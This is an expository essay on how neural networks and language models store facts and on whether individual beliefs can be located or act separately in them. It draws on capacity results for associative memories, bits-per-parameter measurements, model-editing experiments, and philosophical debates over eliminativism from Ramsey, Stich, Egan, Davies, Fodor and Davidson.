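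Nichani, Lee and Bietti (2024) proved in *Understanding Factual Recall in Transformers via Associative Memories* that, with random keys and values, the plain sum of outer products can hold on the order of $d^2$ items, or roughly one per weight, apart from logarithmic factors. The memory scores every possible answer and picks the highest, so it can retrieve the right answer without reproducing its value exactly, as long as interference doesn't raise a wrong answer's score above the right one's.

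Barnfield and colleagues give a short argument for where that happens. With $n$ items, the right answer scores about 1, while each wrong answer scores a random amount with a typical size of $\sqrt{n}/d$. The largest of $n$ such amounts is about $\sqrt{2n\log n}/d$. Setting this equal to 1 gives the limit

$$d^2 = 2n\log n$$

They then proved that the limit is exact for large memories, meaning that above it some matrix retrieves every item and below it none does. For $d = 1{,}000$ the formula gives about 46,000 items, compared with 1,000 for orthogonal keys. Giorlandino, Goldt and Maillard (2026) independently reached the same limit in *Factual recall in linear associative memories*, using methods from statistical physics.

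According to Giorlandino and colleagues, the best matrix raises the score of each right answer just above those of its strongest competitors, whereas the plain sum of outer products gives the right answers scores that vary widely. In a nearly full memory, therefore, every item has only a slim margin, which depends on all the other items. Updating one item could change the top-scoring answer for some of the others, even if it shifts their scores only slightly.

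Smolensky (1990), in *Tensor Product Variable Binding and the Representation of Symbolic Structures*, described a similar pattern for superposed activations. A network can recover the parts of a structure with complete accuracy until the structure exceeds the network's capacity, and then errors grow gradually. Barnfield and colleagues found a comparable pattern for weights, where a memory past its limit can no longer rank every right answer first but can still rank them near the top. Whether an item counts as stored then depends on how high we require its right answer to rank.

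### Hidden units and their order

Hidden units help when keys overlap heavily. Nichani and colleagues built an MLP whose hidden layer has roughly the effect of raising each overlap to a power. Cubing the 0.6 overlap between items 1 and 2, for example, reduces it to about 0.22, while each key's overlap with itself stays at 1. Facts about the same subject, such as France's capital and France's president, need this help because their keys have the subject in common.

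But hidden units also make it harder to compare one network with another. A network with one hidden layer computes

$$f(x) = \sum_j a_j\,\sigma(w_j\cdot x + b_j)$$

where $w_j$ and $b_j$ are the incoming weights and the bias of hidden unit $j$, $a_j$ holds its outgoing weights, and $\sigma$ is the activation function. A sum does not depend on the order of its terms, which is why swapping two hidden units along with their weights leaves every output the same. Network A's four hidden units can stand in 24 orders, and a layer of 100 units has about $10^{158}$.

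Zhao, Walters and Yu (2025), in *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces*, survey this and other changes that leave a network's function intact. With the common activation function ReLU, which turns negative totals into 0 and leaves positive ones unchanged, doubling a unit's incoming weights and bias and halving its outgoing weights keeps the function the same. In a transformer's attention component, one can apply any invertible matrix to one set of weights and its inverse to another. A claim such as "weight 4,017 is 0.3" therefore describes one of many sets of weights that compute the same function.

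These symmetries do not prevent an item from being separated from the others. If a change to the weights erases one item from a network, the same change, reordered to match, erases that item from the reordered network. A mapping from propositions to weights could allow for this by treating all reorderings of a network as one case.

Symmetry also accounts for only some of the differences between networks. *Hidden symmetries of ReLU networks* (2023) reports that for some networks, the function computed over all possible inputs determines all the weights, apart from reordering and rescaling. Two networks that agree only on sixteen propositions can compute different functions on other inputs, and then no reordering will turn one into the other.

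### How much a network can store

Nichani and colleagues also studied a small transformer, with one attention layer and one MLP, that had to find a subject and a relation among irrelevant tokens and give the matching answer. They proved that it can answer every question if the number of either attention weights or MLP weights is large enough, roughly in proportion to the number of facts. In their experiments, trained models could make up for a smaller MLP with more attention weights. A perfect score on the facts therefore does not show which component stores them.

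Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, measured storage in bits. They trained language models from scratch on generated biographies of imaginary people, then calculated the fewest bits a model would need to answer as accurately as it did. Picking one of $D$ equally likely options takes $\log_2 D$ bits, so a birth date in their data, with 67,200 possibilities, was worth about 16 bits.

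Their models stored about 2 bits per parameter (a weight or bias) when training presented each fact 1,000 times, and about 1 bit when it did so 100 times. The 2-bit rate held for models of different shapes and sizes, and it held approximately even for models with no MLPs. Rounding each parameter to 8 bits after training did not reduce the rate, but rounding to 4 bits cut it to 0.7 bits per parameter.

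At 2 bits per parameter, a birth date takes up the capacity of eight parameters on average, though no particular eight need hold it. A scheme that reserved eight parameters for each date would reach the same rate, so the figure alone cannot show that storage is distributed. It is, however, evidence against the most local scheme, in which each fact has its own hidden unit. In a model whose residual stream has 768 numbers, each MLP hidden unit has 1,536 weights, which is enough capacity for about 190 birth dates if the 2 bits per parameter are spread evenly.

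The number of bits stored per parameter varies with the task and the training. In *How much do language models memorize?* (2025), Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues trained models on random sequences and found that they stored about 3.6 bits per parameter. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) applied a similar method to another family of transformers and found about 0.78.

Researchers can also build fact-storing MLPs without training them on the facts. *Constructing Efficient Fact-Storing MLPs for Transformers* (2025) gives a method for calculating the weights from the facts and their embeddings. The paper also identifies a property of the answers' embeddings that predicts how many facts per parameter an MLP can store, for both constructed and trained MLPs. An MLP built with the method in *MLPs are Hebbians* (2026) needs at most three times as many parameters as a trained MLP to store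 the same number of facts.

Such a recipe is a systematic mapping in one direction, from a whole set of facts to weights that store them. This does not imply that training arrives at the same weights, or that anyone could run the recipe backwards and read the facts off a trained network.

### When the embeddings can change

Most of these proofs assume that the embeddings are random and fixed, so the facts must be stored in the other weights. In a real language model, training adjusts the embeddings too. In *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?*, Basareh, Sanjay and colleagues (2026) trained small one-layer transformers on random facts to find the narrowest model that could memorise them all. Every subject and answer was a single token with its own trainable embedding.

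The width a model needed grew only with the logarithm of the number of facts. For 49,920 facts, the attention and MLP components together had just 4,617 parameters. The facts amounted to about 700,000 bits, or roughly 150 bits for each of those parameters, far more than they could plausibly hold. Most of the information must have been in the embeddings, which made up 99% of all parameters. Across all parameters, Basareh and colleagues found 2.04 to 2.19 bits per parameter in their larger data sets, close to the figure from Allen-Zhu and Li.

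Facts of the same form can end up mostly in the MLP, the attention weights or the embeddings, depending on which of these the designer makes large and trainable. Storage was partly local in the models that Basareh and colleagues trained. Each subject had its own list of about 19 numbers, but all facts about that subject, and any facts to which the subject was the answer, shared the list.

They also tested facts with a pattern, such as symmetric relations, where "A is a sibling of B" comes with "B is a sibling of A". Well-tuned models could memorise these with fewer dimensions than the same number of random facts, but this advantage disappeared with less careful tuning. Whether a network uses such a pattern or stores the facts one by one can therefore depend on details of training that do not show in its answers to the training questions.

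Trained embeddings can also have a structure that the idealised memories lack. Noroozizadeh, Nagarajan and colleagues (2025) trained networks to memorise which points of a large graph are neighbours (*Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why*). The networks arranged the embeddings so that points a few links apart lay close together, even if they had never appeared together in training. A lookup memory would instead give the points arbitrary embeddings and keep the links in a separate matrix. With the learned arrangement, the trained networks could find long paths that they had not seen as a whole. So far, the evidence for this kind of reasoning comes from artificial tasks, not ordinary language.

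In the simplest version of this geometric memory, the score for a link between points $u$ and $v$ is the overlap of their embeddings, and no separate term represents the link. To erase the link, we have to move at least one of the two points, and the scores of that point's other links also depend on its position. As in the two-weight memory, we can move $u$ so that only its overlap with $v$ changes if the embeddings of the other points leave a direction free, which they generally do not when there are more points than dimensions.

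## Whether one stored belief can act apart from the others

Erasing one item from a memory without disturbing the rest shows only that the item can be lost separately. In the common-sense view, a belief can also contribute to one piece of thinking without contributing to another.

Ramsey and colleagues illustrate this with Inspector Clouseau, the film detective. A butler tells Clouseau that he spent the evening at the village hotel and came back on the morning train. Clouseau believes that the hotel is closed for the season and the morning train is out of service, and he concludes that the butler is lying. He may have relied on his belief about the train, the one about the hotel, or both. On the common-sense view, there is a fact about which beliefs he relied on, even though he reaches the same conclusion in all three cases.

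The same question arises about an action when Alice has two reasons for going to her office. Ramsey and colleagues say that such questions have no clear meaning for a network like Network A.

### Beliefs as dispositions

The philosophers Ned Block and Frank Jackson suggested, roughly, that each belief could be its own lasting disposition of the network. The belief that dogs have fur would be Network A's disposition to produce a certain pattern of activations whenever it receives the code for that proposition. The network has this disposition even while it is idle, just as a sugar cube is disposed to dissolve in water even while it is dry.

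Ramsey and colleagues accept that these dispositions last but reply that the dispositions cannot act independently. Suppose a network has separate dispositions for the proposition about the train, the proposition about the hotel, and the proposition that the butler is lying. They see no way to make sense of the claim that the train disposition helped the network respond to the butler proposition and the hotel disposition did not. In Network A, they write, the disposition behind one activation pattern is "functionally inseparable" from the disposition behind another.

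One stored belief may be able to act apart from the others even if they all share the same physical basis. The same molecules make a sugar cube both soluble and flammable, yet its flammability plays no part when it dissolves in tea.

Network A is also a poor place to look for anything like Clouseau's inference, because it classifies one proposition at a time and never uses one output as a premise for another. No such inference occurs in a written list of sixteen sentences marked "true" or "false" either, even though each sentence has its own line.

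### From no separate part to no separate role

Egan sets out the argument of Ramsey and colleagues in four steps:

1. The network has no discrete, identifiable parts that represent individual propositions.
2. Therefore, the representation of a particular proposition cannot plausibly play a causal role in the network's computation.
3. Common-sense psychology implies that particular beliefs do play causal roles on particular occasions.
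4. Therefore, if networks of this kind are the best models of human thought, common-sense psychology is false.

Egan rejects the move from step 1 to step 2. The move assumes that a representation must be a discrete part of the network to have effects, and Ramsey and colleagues don't argue for this. They would have to show that distributed representations make no difference to what the network does, but researchers who study such representations usually treat them as causes.

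However, Egan's wording of step 2 is stronger than Ramsey and colleagues need. They could accept that the stored information about the hotel affects the network's outputs and still deny that it can affect one output without affecting another. The argument would then require that a lack of separate parts implies a lack of separate roles.

A linear memory with two weights shows that this does not follow either. Suppose the input code for "The morning train is out of service" is (0.6, 0.8) and the code for "The hotel is closed" is (0.8, −0.6). Adding the two codes gives the weights (1.4, 0.2), which return 1, for "true", on both propositions. Both weights help store both beliefs. A third input represents the question of whether the butler is lying, and its code is a mixture of the first two that depends on what Clouseau has in mind. An output above 0.5 means the butler is lying.

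| What Clouseau has in mind | Input | Share from the train belief | Share from the hotel belief | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The train | (0.54, 0.72) | 0.9 | 0 | 0.9 |
| The hotel | (0.72, −0.54) | 0 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Both | (0.84, 0.12) | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1.2 |

A belief's share is how much the output would fall if we erased that belief by subtracting its code from the weights. When Clouseau has the train in mind, erasing the train belief reduces the output to 0, but erasing the hotel belief doesn't change it. So a distributed belief can affect the output on one occasion but not on another, even though the weights that store it are used both times.

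The example is artificial because the two codes do not overlap and we chose the mixtures by hand. The input also determines which belief has an effect, because a network with fixed weights and no randomness processes the same input the same way every time unless it carries over activations from earlier. Clouseau may be similar, since seeing a railway timetable could remind him of the train.

The shares also do not correspond to places in the network. When the input is the train, one weight contributes 0.756 and the other 0.144, for a total of 0.9. That total can also be divided into 0.9 for the train belief and 0 for the hotel belief, but no connection carries either of those amounts. The two beliefs therefore have separate causal roles even though they are not stored in separate places.

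### The sickle-cell gene

Egan has another reply, which would apply even if step 2 were true. If the states that make up beliefs appear in none of the causal laws of connectionist theory, beliefs could still be causes, unless every cause in one science must appear as a unit in the laws of the science below it.

Egan's counterexample is the gene for sickle-cell anaemia, which molecular geneticists say causes the disease. She thinks the complex chemical structure that makes up the gene is unlikely to have any special significance in biochemistry, but this does not cast doubt on the geneticists' claim. She argues that common-sense psychology can likewise treat a belief as a discrete cause even if the network theory has no discrete item to match it.

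The analogy supports her point about causes, but it is a poor model of a distributed belief because the gene has a specific location on chromosome 11. The sickle-cell version differs from the usual one by a single DNA base, and a biochemist can identify it without having any law about it.

Sound is a closer comparison. The same air carries a singer's note and a drumbeat, and no group of air molecules carries only the note. Yet the note may shatter a wine glass without the drumbeat contributing, because only the note matches the frequency at which the glass vibrates. Much as in the two-weight memory, whether one of several overlapping items has an effect depends on what receives it.

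### What common sense implies about the brain

Step 3 raises the question of how much common-sense psychology implies about the inner workings of the mind. Egan defends what she calls a minimalist reading, on which common-sense psychology implies that beliefs and desires are internal states that cause behaviour, but implies nothing about how the brain realises them. A typical generalisation, which doesn't mention discrete structures, is that people will usually take an action if they want something and believe that the action is the only way to get it.

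Egan's evidence comes partly from developmental psychology. Children can competently explain behaviour in terms of beliefs and desires by the age of six, and she knows of no evidence that they think these causes must be separate structures in the head. Adults largely agree about who believes what, although few have any idea what beliefs are made of.

Common-sense psychology could still be false on the minimalist reading. Egan imagines a robot that behaves exactly like a person because Martian scientists move its limbs by remote control. Its behaviour would not come from its own beliefs. If most people were such robots, common-sense psychology would be false, but discovering that the brain stores information in a distributed way would not refute it.

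Bogdan, in *The Architectural Nonchalance of Commonsense Psychology*, presents a similar point as a dilemma. A network could implement separate beliefs without being built from separate parts, in the same sense that exchanges of money consist of paper transactions. If common sense requires only this, connectionism does not contradict it, and if philosophers say it requires more, they misrepresent it. Bogdan goes further than Egan by regarding common-sense psychology as a practice for gathering and sharing information about other people, not as an early theory of the mind.

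Minimalism doesn't remove the difficulty about Clouseau, because Egan accepts that beliefs are internal causes. Something in Clouseau must therefore differ between relying only on the train belief and relying only on the hotel belief, even if the difference involves his whole brain. A network in which nothing differed between the two cases would conflict with the minimalist reading too. In the two-weight memory, the input provides the difference.

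Minimalism also doesn't help us locate a belief. If our common-sense idea of belief implies nothing about how the brain realises beliefs, knowing that someone has a belief gives us no reason to expect a particular part of the brain to hold it.

### Clark's counterfactual test

The philosopher Andy Clark argues in *Beyond Eliminativism* that a good high-level description can group together mechanisms that differ physically. Talk of beliefs might do this even if it picks out no discrete states in an individual's processing. But this leaves open how to tell which belief caused a particular action.

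In *Radical Ascent* (1991), an exchange with Stich, Clark proposed a test for whether a belief caused an action. According to *Do True Believers Exist?*, Stich's half of the exchange, Clark accepts that individual beliefs must be able to have individual effects but denies that each has to be a functionally distinct state of the network. Clark calls his position "dog-legged realism" because it has two stages with a turn between them. The first is to establish that a being is the right sort of thing to have beliefs, which requires at least a conscious mental life and a grasp of the concepts involved. The second is to identify the beliefs that caused an action by asking whether the action would have happened without them.

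Stich gives the example of someone who sees a car crash and dials 999, the British emergency number. The person also believes that cats have fur. They would still have dialled without the belief about cats, but not without the belief about the crash, so only the belief about the crash counts as a cause. This conclusion does not require finding either belief in the network.

Stich objects that Clark's test fails when a person has more than one sufficient reason. Suppose Clouseau drew his conclusion from the train belief alone. Without it, he might have remembered that the hotel was closed and drawn the same conclusion from that. Clark's test would then wrongly imply that the train belief was not a cause. Stich adds that such cases are common, because people often have several beliefs that would lead them to the same conclusion or decision.

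The two-weight memory has a related problem when Clouseau has both beliefs in mind. Erasing either one lowers the output from 1.2 to 0.6, which still means that the butler is lying. By this test, neither belief is a cause, though erasing both would reduce the output to 0.

One possible solution is to hold everything else constant, including what comes to mind. If Clouseau is thinking of the train and we erase the train belief without changing the input, the output falls to 0, since the hotel belief can't take its place. We can also measure the size of the effect, so that the drop from 1.2 to 0.6 counts as an effect. Experimenters can do both far more easily with an artificial network than with a person.

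Clark's test does not require locating a belief, but the repaired version requires a change that removes one belief and nothing else. When a memory holds more items than it has dimensions, an exact change of this kind may not exist, and there may be more than one way to divide an output into shares.

In the same paper, Stich withdrew his support for the conclusion that he, Ramsey and Garon had drawn about belief. Getting from the claim that common sense is wrong about many features of beliefs to the claim that there are no beliefs requires a theory of what the word "belief" refers to. On a simple theory, the word refers only to things that fit nearly everything people say about beliefs. But then even minor errors in a theory would mean that the things it describes do not exist. On a more generous theory, people could be badly wrong about beliefs and still be talking about something real.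 Stich came to think that no correct theory of reference decides such cases, and that the claim that there are no beliefs is therefore probably neither true nor false. This doesn't affect whether a network's stored items can act separately.

### One mechanism for one meaning

Ramsey and colleagues ask whether different beliefs can act separately. The philosopher Martin Davies asks whether the same piece of understanding operates wherever it is relevant. In *Concepts, Connectionism, and the Language of Thought* (1991), he argues that connectionism is in tension with the common-sense idea of a thinker.

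Egan illustrates Davies's argument with two bachelors, Oscar and Elmer. Someone who knows that both are bachelors can infer that Oscar is unmarried and that Elmer is unmarried. For Davies, both inferences come from one ability, mastery of the concept of a bachelor, and one state of the thinker should explain both. He calls this *causal systematicity*. A process is causally systematic with respect to a pattern in its inputs and outputs if one mechanism mediates all the transitions that fit the pattern. Sharing some component is not enough. A system with separate rules for Oscar and Elmer would give the right answers but would not be causally systematic.

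Davies thinks that distributed networks typically fail because they lack a common internal element for the mechanism to work on. He uses Smolensky's example of a network with slightly different activation patterns for coffee in a cup, coffee in a jar and coffee with sugar. The patterns resemble one another, but no part is identical in all of them. Stich (1994), in *The Virtues, Challenges and Implications of Connectionism*, describes a more extreme case, a network Jeffrey Elman built to predict the next word in a sequence. In that network, every occurrence of a word has its own internal pattern. Davies concludes that if the human mind is a network of this kind, people do not meet a necessary condition for having beliefs. He thinks the only way to avoid this conclusion is to accept behaviourism, on which being a thinker depends on behaviour alone.

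However, one mechanism can respond to a family of patterns even if no unit is active in all of them. For example, a unit with three weights of 1 receives a total of 2 from each of the patterns (1, 1, 0), (1, 0, 1) and (0, 1, 1), so it can respond to all three in the same way. Davies could reply that the patterns share a property, their total. If that counts, distributed networks can meet his requirement, and experiments are needed to find out whether a particular network does.

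Egan objects to the requirement itself. She accepts that both inferences may come from mastery of one concept, but denies that common sense has any view about what this mastery involves. She thinks Davies took his account of it from the classical theory of the mind as a computer that manipulates symbols. If so, we should expect distributed networks not to fit the account, and their failure to fit it does not show that people lack beliefs.

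### Budding's case for language models

Budding (2025) argues in *What Do Large Language Models Know?* that some language models satisfy a version of Davies's requirement. She uses his notion of tacit knowledge, which requires more than behaving as a rule prescribes but less than having the rule written down. A system has tacit knowledge of a rule if the rule describes a structure inside it that causes its behaviour.

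Davies sets three conditions for this. First, the inputs and outputs must have meanings, which Budding thinks is clearly true of text. Second, the processing must be causally systematic. For example, one causal factor should produce the answer "Paris" to every question about where the Eiffel Tower is, and another should produce "Berlin" for questions about the Brandenburg Gate. A system that had memorised each question separately would not meet this condition. Third, inputs with the same meaning must share a property that makes the system process them in the same way. Davies calls this property syntactic, though it has nothing to do with grammar.

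Budding relaxes the last condition, requiring only that the embedding layer place inputs with similar meanings close together in the space of possible inputs, not that they have an identical property. She cites evidence that the positions of embeddings reflect similarities in meaning, and suggests that nearby inputs tend to follow similar paths through the model.

For repeated words, a transformer may meet even Davies's strict condition at the start of processing. The token for "coffee" starts with the same embedding wherever it occurs, and context changes its representation only in later layers. Budding's weaker condition matters more for paraphrases that use different words. But similar representations alone can't guarantee a common mechanism. The names of two capital cities may also have similar embeddings, and the model has to give different answers about them.

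Budding's case for causal systematicity therefore depends almost entirely on the editing experiments of Meng and colleagues. They changed the weights of GPT-J, a language model, to replace one fact with another. The new answer usually carried over to paraphrases of the question, and most unrelated answers stayed the same. Budding takes this as preliminary evidence that the edited component works as a common causal factor. She also uses the success with paraphrases to support her claim that similar inputs are processed in similar ways, so two of the three conditions rely on the same experiments.

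The experiments are good evidence that differently worded questions about one fact depend on shared processing, but weaker evidence that the edited component originally stored the fact. An edit could succeed because information about the fact passes through that component, even if the fact is stored elsewhere. Davies's definition excludes components that only pass information along.

Budding acknowledges that some edits affect unrelated answers or fail to carry over to paraphrases. She also cites a 2023 replication in which Hase and colleagues found that edits in other places worked about as well as edits where the tracing method had located the fact. She concludes that the method may not reliably find the common factor, which may extend over several layers. She also notes that GPT-J is an early model.

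Even a perfect edit would not answer Clouseau's question. It would show that the answers to many questions depend on one stored fact, but not which of two stored facts produced a particular answer when either would have been enough.

### Beliefs against a background

Egan's and Clark's replies preserve the common-sense idea that one belief can be active while another is idle. Corbí accepts this too, but he denies that beliefs are as discrete as Ramsey and colleagues assume. A belief explains an action only against an extensive background of skills, desires and other beliefs. Clouseau's belief about the train counts against the butler only because Clouseau also believes that nobody can arrive on a train that is not running. Corbí argues that if enough of the background changed, the belief's content and effects would change.

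Ramsey and colleagues had already allowed that a person might need many related beliefs before acquiring a new one. Corbí makes the stronger claim that the background continues to determine what a belief is and does after the person has acquired it. But he calls for only a moderate holism, since most of the background stays the same from day to day and beliefs therefore keep some independence.

Corbí also uses the argument against the theory that the mind stores beliefs as separate sentences. Adding a sentence to such a store leaves the old sentences unchanged. If adding a belief slightly changes the content of many old beliefs, the same sentences must correspond to slightly different beliefs after every addition. A network in which items affect one another would then fit common-sense beliefs better than a store of perfectly discrete items.

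He suggests that a network could have the right degree of independence if it consisted of modules with limited connections between them and most new items required only small changes to the weights. A stored item would be at work when the features of the connections that encode it were active across the network. He expects this will often be a matter of degree.

This criterion would not distinguish one belief from another in Network A, because the network uses every hidden unit and output weight for every question. The shares in the two-weight memory fit his idea of degrees better. They are 0.9 and 0 when Clouseau has only the train in mind, and 0.6 each when he has both beliefs in mind.

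Corbí's criterion for when a belief is at work also applies only "once we have individuated the specifications in connectivity patterns that encode each representation". It can therefore be used only after someone has found how the network encodes that belief.

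## Whether a mapping that holds in one network is enough

Even if a researcher found out how Network A encodes that dogs have fur, that would not answer another argument from Ramsey and colleagues, which is about what different networks have in common. They credit the idea to the philosopher Jerry Fodor, a leading defender of the theory that the mind stores beliefs as sentences in an inner language.

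### The argument in steps

With Corbí's restatement included, the argument runs as follows:

1. Common-sense psychology treats "believes that dogs have fur" as a projectible predicate, one that supports generalisations about new cases.
2. Indefinitely many networks can store the proposition that dogs have fur.
3. How a network stores it depends on what else the network stores.
4. A specification of the encoding therefore applies to one network only.
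5. So the networks that store the proposition have no projectible feature in common that connectionist theory can describe.
6. The most anyone could establish is a token-token correlation, between one belief and one state of one network.
7. Common-sense psychology requires a systematic mapping, so these networks contain nothing that could be a belief.

Ramsey and colleagues express step 5 by calling the networks a "chaotically disjunctive set". "Disjunctive" means that the set can only be described by a list joined by "or", such as "a network with these weights, or those weights, or those", which continues indefinitely with no rule for what comes next. They add that training on a few more or fewer than their seventeen propositions would produce another network, as different from A and B as A and B are from each other.

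Corbí sets out the argument in order to answer it, so step 6 is not his own conclusion.

### Whether belief is projectible

Ramsey and colleagues support step 1 by citing how psychologists test models of memory. Experimenters tell people, for example, that the policeman arrested the hippie, and assume that each person will remember this with a certain probability. The people who remember it may differ in many ways, but the theory treats them as a single kind.

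Ladbury rejects the assumption behind step 1. He argues that both those who believe in inner beliefs and those who deny them misread everyday psychological language as aiming at lawlike generalisations. One of his reasons is that we judge reasoning to be good or bad, which he thinks we could not do if common-sense psychology were a theory. Someone who believes that snow delays the train and that it has snowed, but does not expect a delay, has made a mistake, whereas a comet that strays from its predicted path has not.

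But a standard for judging people can also be a fairly reliable guide to what they will do. Most people in that position do expect the train to be late, and we plan around this. Step 1 needs only that much reliability.

### Relative to one network

Step 3 is true of only some descriptions of an encoding. In the two-weight memory, erasing item 1 meant subtracting a part that depended on the other item stored with it, but the condition for storing item 1 was the same in every memory.

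Step 4 fails to distinguish the values that describe an encoding from the rule that produces them. A specification can be relative to each network and still come from a rule that covers them all. For example, the sun rises at a different time in every town, yet one formula gives all the times from the date and the town's position. Similarly, the four weights that add "Fish have eggs" to Network A would have different values in another network with the same input codes, but the same four subtractions would produce them.

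Step 5 doesn't follow from the variety of encodings either. Ramsey and colleagues cite temperature as a standard example of successful reduction, because physicists identify the temperature of a gas with the average kinetic energy of its molecules. Two samples of air at 20°C have molecules in different places, moving at different speeds. A molecule-by-molecule description of every such sample would be a chaotic list, but the average kinetic energy is the same in all of them. A stored proposition might likewise be identified with some quantity calculated from all of a network's weights.

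This possibility does not show that such a quantity exists. Average kinetic energy matches thermometer readings, but one can also calculate it from the motions of the molecules without a thermometer, and it helps explain the pressure of a gas. A property proposed as the encoding of a proposition should have comparable uses.

Step 5 also depends on what counts as the language of connectionist theory. Responding to a proposal that connectionists should use only units, connections and rules known to be true of neurons, Goldsmith (1998) argues that the theoretical terms of connectionist models are more abstract descriptions of a network's functional properties, not nodes and connections. If Goldsmith is right, comparing two networks weight by weight is not enough to establish step 5.

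### Fodor on the special sciences

Another reply accepts step 5 but denies that it matters. Fodor himself had given the reasons in a 1974 article, *Special Sciences*, which was about sciences other than basic physics, such as economics and psychology. Economists make generalisations about monetary exchange, but people have paid one another with strings of shells, with banknotes and by signing cheques. A physical description that covered all these exchanges would be a list of very different things joined by "or". Fodor concluded that each exchange is a physical event, but that the economic kind matches no physical kind. Philosophers call this multiple realisation.

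If believing that dogs have fur is like being money, which can take many physical forms, we should expect the networks that have this belief to differ with no clear pattern. *Believes that dogs have fur* could still be a legitimate kind in psychology.

Fodor also suggested the argument to Ramsey and colleagues. He thought that networks were at most a way of implementing a mind that works with inner sentences, so he could use the argument against networks as psychological theories while still holding that people have beliefs. Ramsey and colleagues expected this response, and say that Fodor might well find their argument congenial.

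They rule out the reply from multiple realisation by considering only networks that are psychological models in their own right, not accounts of the machinery underneath. So understood, a network competes with common-sense psychology at the same level, and at most one of them can be right. The kinetic theory of heat competed in the same way with the older theory that heat is a fluid called caloric.

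The argument depends heavily on that condition, which Ramsey and colleagues themselves describe as a point about how to interpret the models, not a feature of the models. The same 73 numbers would count against the existence of beliefs if a researcher offered Network A as a rival to common-sense psychology, but not if the researcher offered it as an implementation of that psychology. Studying the weights alone will therefore not settle which interpretation is right. *Connectionism isn't magic*, a reply to Ramsey and colleagues, argues that networks in this style can supplement a theory built on common-sense psychology instead of competing with it.

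The philosopher Jaegwon Kim raised a more serious difficulty for Fodor in 1992. "Jade" is the name of two different minerals, jadeite and nephrite. If every sample tested so far were jadeite, we would have little reason to expect the same results from nephrite, so "jade" is a poor predicate for generalising, or not "projectible". Kim inferred that if the physical realisations of a psychological kind have nothing in common, the kind should not be projectible either.

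Kim's point, applied to networks, makes it hard to hold both step 1 and step 5. If networks that store "Dogs have fur" share nothing of interest, we would not expect to predict much about a new network from the fact that it stores this proposition.

Despite their different weights, these networks all agree that dogs have fur because they were all trained to give that answer. But this explains their agreement only on propositions they were trained on. Nothing so far guarantees that two networks trained on Network A's propositions will agree that cats have legs, which neither has seen. If they usually do agree, they probably share something more than the trained answers, such as a regularity that both learned from the input codes.

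### Davidson on single events

The philosopher Donald Davidson went further than Fodor in separating particular events from kinds. In *Mental Events* (1970), he started from three claims. Mental events, such as noticing that it is raining, cause physical events, and physical events cause them. Whenever one event causes another, a strict law covers the two. No strict laws connect mental events, described as mental, with physical ones.

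Davidson argued that all three can be true if every mental event that has such causal relations is also a physical event. The law then covers the event under its physical description. Someone's noticing the rain may be identical to a particular event in their brain, even if no law links noticing rain with brain events of that type. He thought there could be no such laws because we attribute beliefs by making sense of a person's attitudes as a whole, using standards of rationality that have no place in physics.

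On this view, a token-token correlation may be the most we can find in people as well as in networks. Brains would then also fail the standard in Step 7, and that failure would be no reason to deny that beliefs exist. Egan makes the related point that tables and chairs are not unreal just because a science does not use them as kinds.

Others require more. Krieger (1993), in *Connectionism, Naturalized Epistemology, and Eliminative Materialism*, assumes that common-sense psychology will survive only if it reduces smoothly, or nearly so, to the best account of the mechanisms of cognition. He acknowledges that some, including Davidson, reject this assumption. Corbí is closer to Krieger, holding that a lower level of description belongs in a theory of cognition only if its types of state relate systematically to types of mental content. So he cannot answer step 7 with a mapping between tokens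 alone.

Davidson's position is also compatible with a rough mapping. He denies that there are strict laws, but step 1 requires only common-sense generalisations, which are about what people typically do.

### What a match in one network is good for

Whether a token-token correlation is enough depends on what we want it for. A mechanic who traces a rattle to a loose bolt has explained the rattle in that car, and can check the explanation by tightening the bolt, without any general law about rattles. Similarly, a researcher who has identified the states that store Clouseau's two beliefs in one network can remove each in turn to find out which one affected the conclusion, whether or not the mapping holds in other networks.

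Finding a mapping in one network does not establish that it holds in another. It may even stop holding in the first network after more training.

A token in Corbí's sense also covers more than a token in Davidson's. Davidson was writing about single events, which happen once, whereas a stored belief lasts and a network may use it thousands of times. If a researcher identifies a state by its effect on one question and then correctly predicts its effect on fifty others, the match has supported generalisation, but only within that network.

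Ramsey and colleagues describe the common-sense view that a belief has its causes and effects in virtue of being the belief *that p*. Kim and other critics objected that Davidson's theory does not guarantee this, because its laws cover events only under their physical descriptions. A belief could be identical with a physical state that has effects, even if its content made no difference to those effects. To show that content matters, we need to compare cases, for instance by checking whether states with the same content have similar effects when their physical details differ. The cases could be different occasions in one network, but comparing networks would be a stronger test.

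### Smolensky's case for belief

Smolensky and Stich had been arguing about this for some time. Stich had suggested in *From connectionism to eliminativism* that if Smolensky's research programme succeeded, its consequences would be more revolutionary than Smolensky allowed, beginning with common-sense psychology. Smolensky took up the challenge in step 5 in his 1995 paper *On the Projectable Predicates of Connectionist Psychology*, where he looked for a property of the weights that all networks holding $p$ would share.

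His proposal uses the space in which one point represents all of a network's weights. With the training standard that Ramsey and colleagues used for true propositions, we can write the region that belongs to $p$ as

$$R_p = \{\theta : f_\theta(x_p) > 0.9\}$$

Here $\theta$ is the complete list of weights and biases, $x_p$ is the input code for $p$, and $f_\theta(x_p)$ is the network's output for that code. A network holds $p$ if its $\theta$ lies in $R_p$. The boundary of $R_p$ is flat for a linear memory but may be curved and complicated for a network with hidden units.

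The proposal has three advantages over a list of networks. The region's definition applies to networks nobody has trained yet. Swapping two hidden units moves a network's point but never takes it out of the region, because the output stays the same. And the region for $p$ is the same whatever else the network stores, so step 3 does not apply to it.

The obvious objection is that the definition only restates the behaviour. Saying that Network A is in the region for "Dogs have fur" just means that it outputs more than 0.9 when given the code for that proposition, so being in the region doesn't explain the output.

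van Gelder, in *Not The Mind's New Science?*, contrasts two views of belief that help to place the proposal. Internalists take beliefs to be discrete representations inside a system, while externalists take them to be some function of its behaviour. Smolensky's property belongs to the weights, which are inside the network. But if the only way to specify the region is through the network's answers, an externalist could accept it without changing anything except the vocabulary.

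The relations between regions do support a projectible generalisation. Under the looser standard, any two-weight memory with these input codes that accepts items 1 and 2 also accepts item 3, because the regions for items 1 and 2 overlap only inside the region for item 3.

The distance from a network's point to the edge of the region also matters, because a network closer to the edge could lose the proposition through a smaller change to its weights. Two networks with hidden units might both output 0.95 for "Dogs have fur" while one is much closer to the edge than the other. The region is defined by behaviour, but it shows this difference when the networks' current outputs do not.

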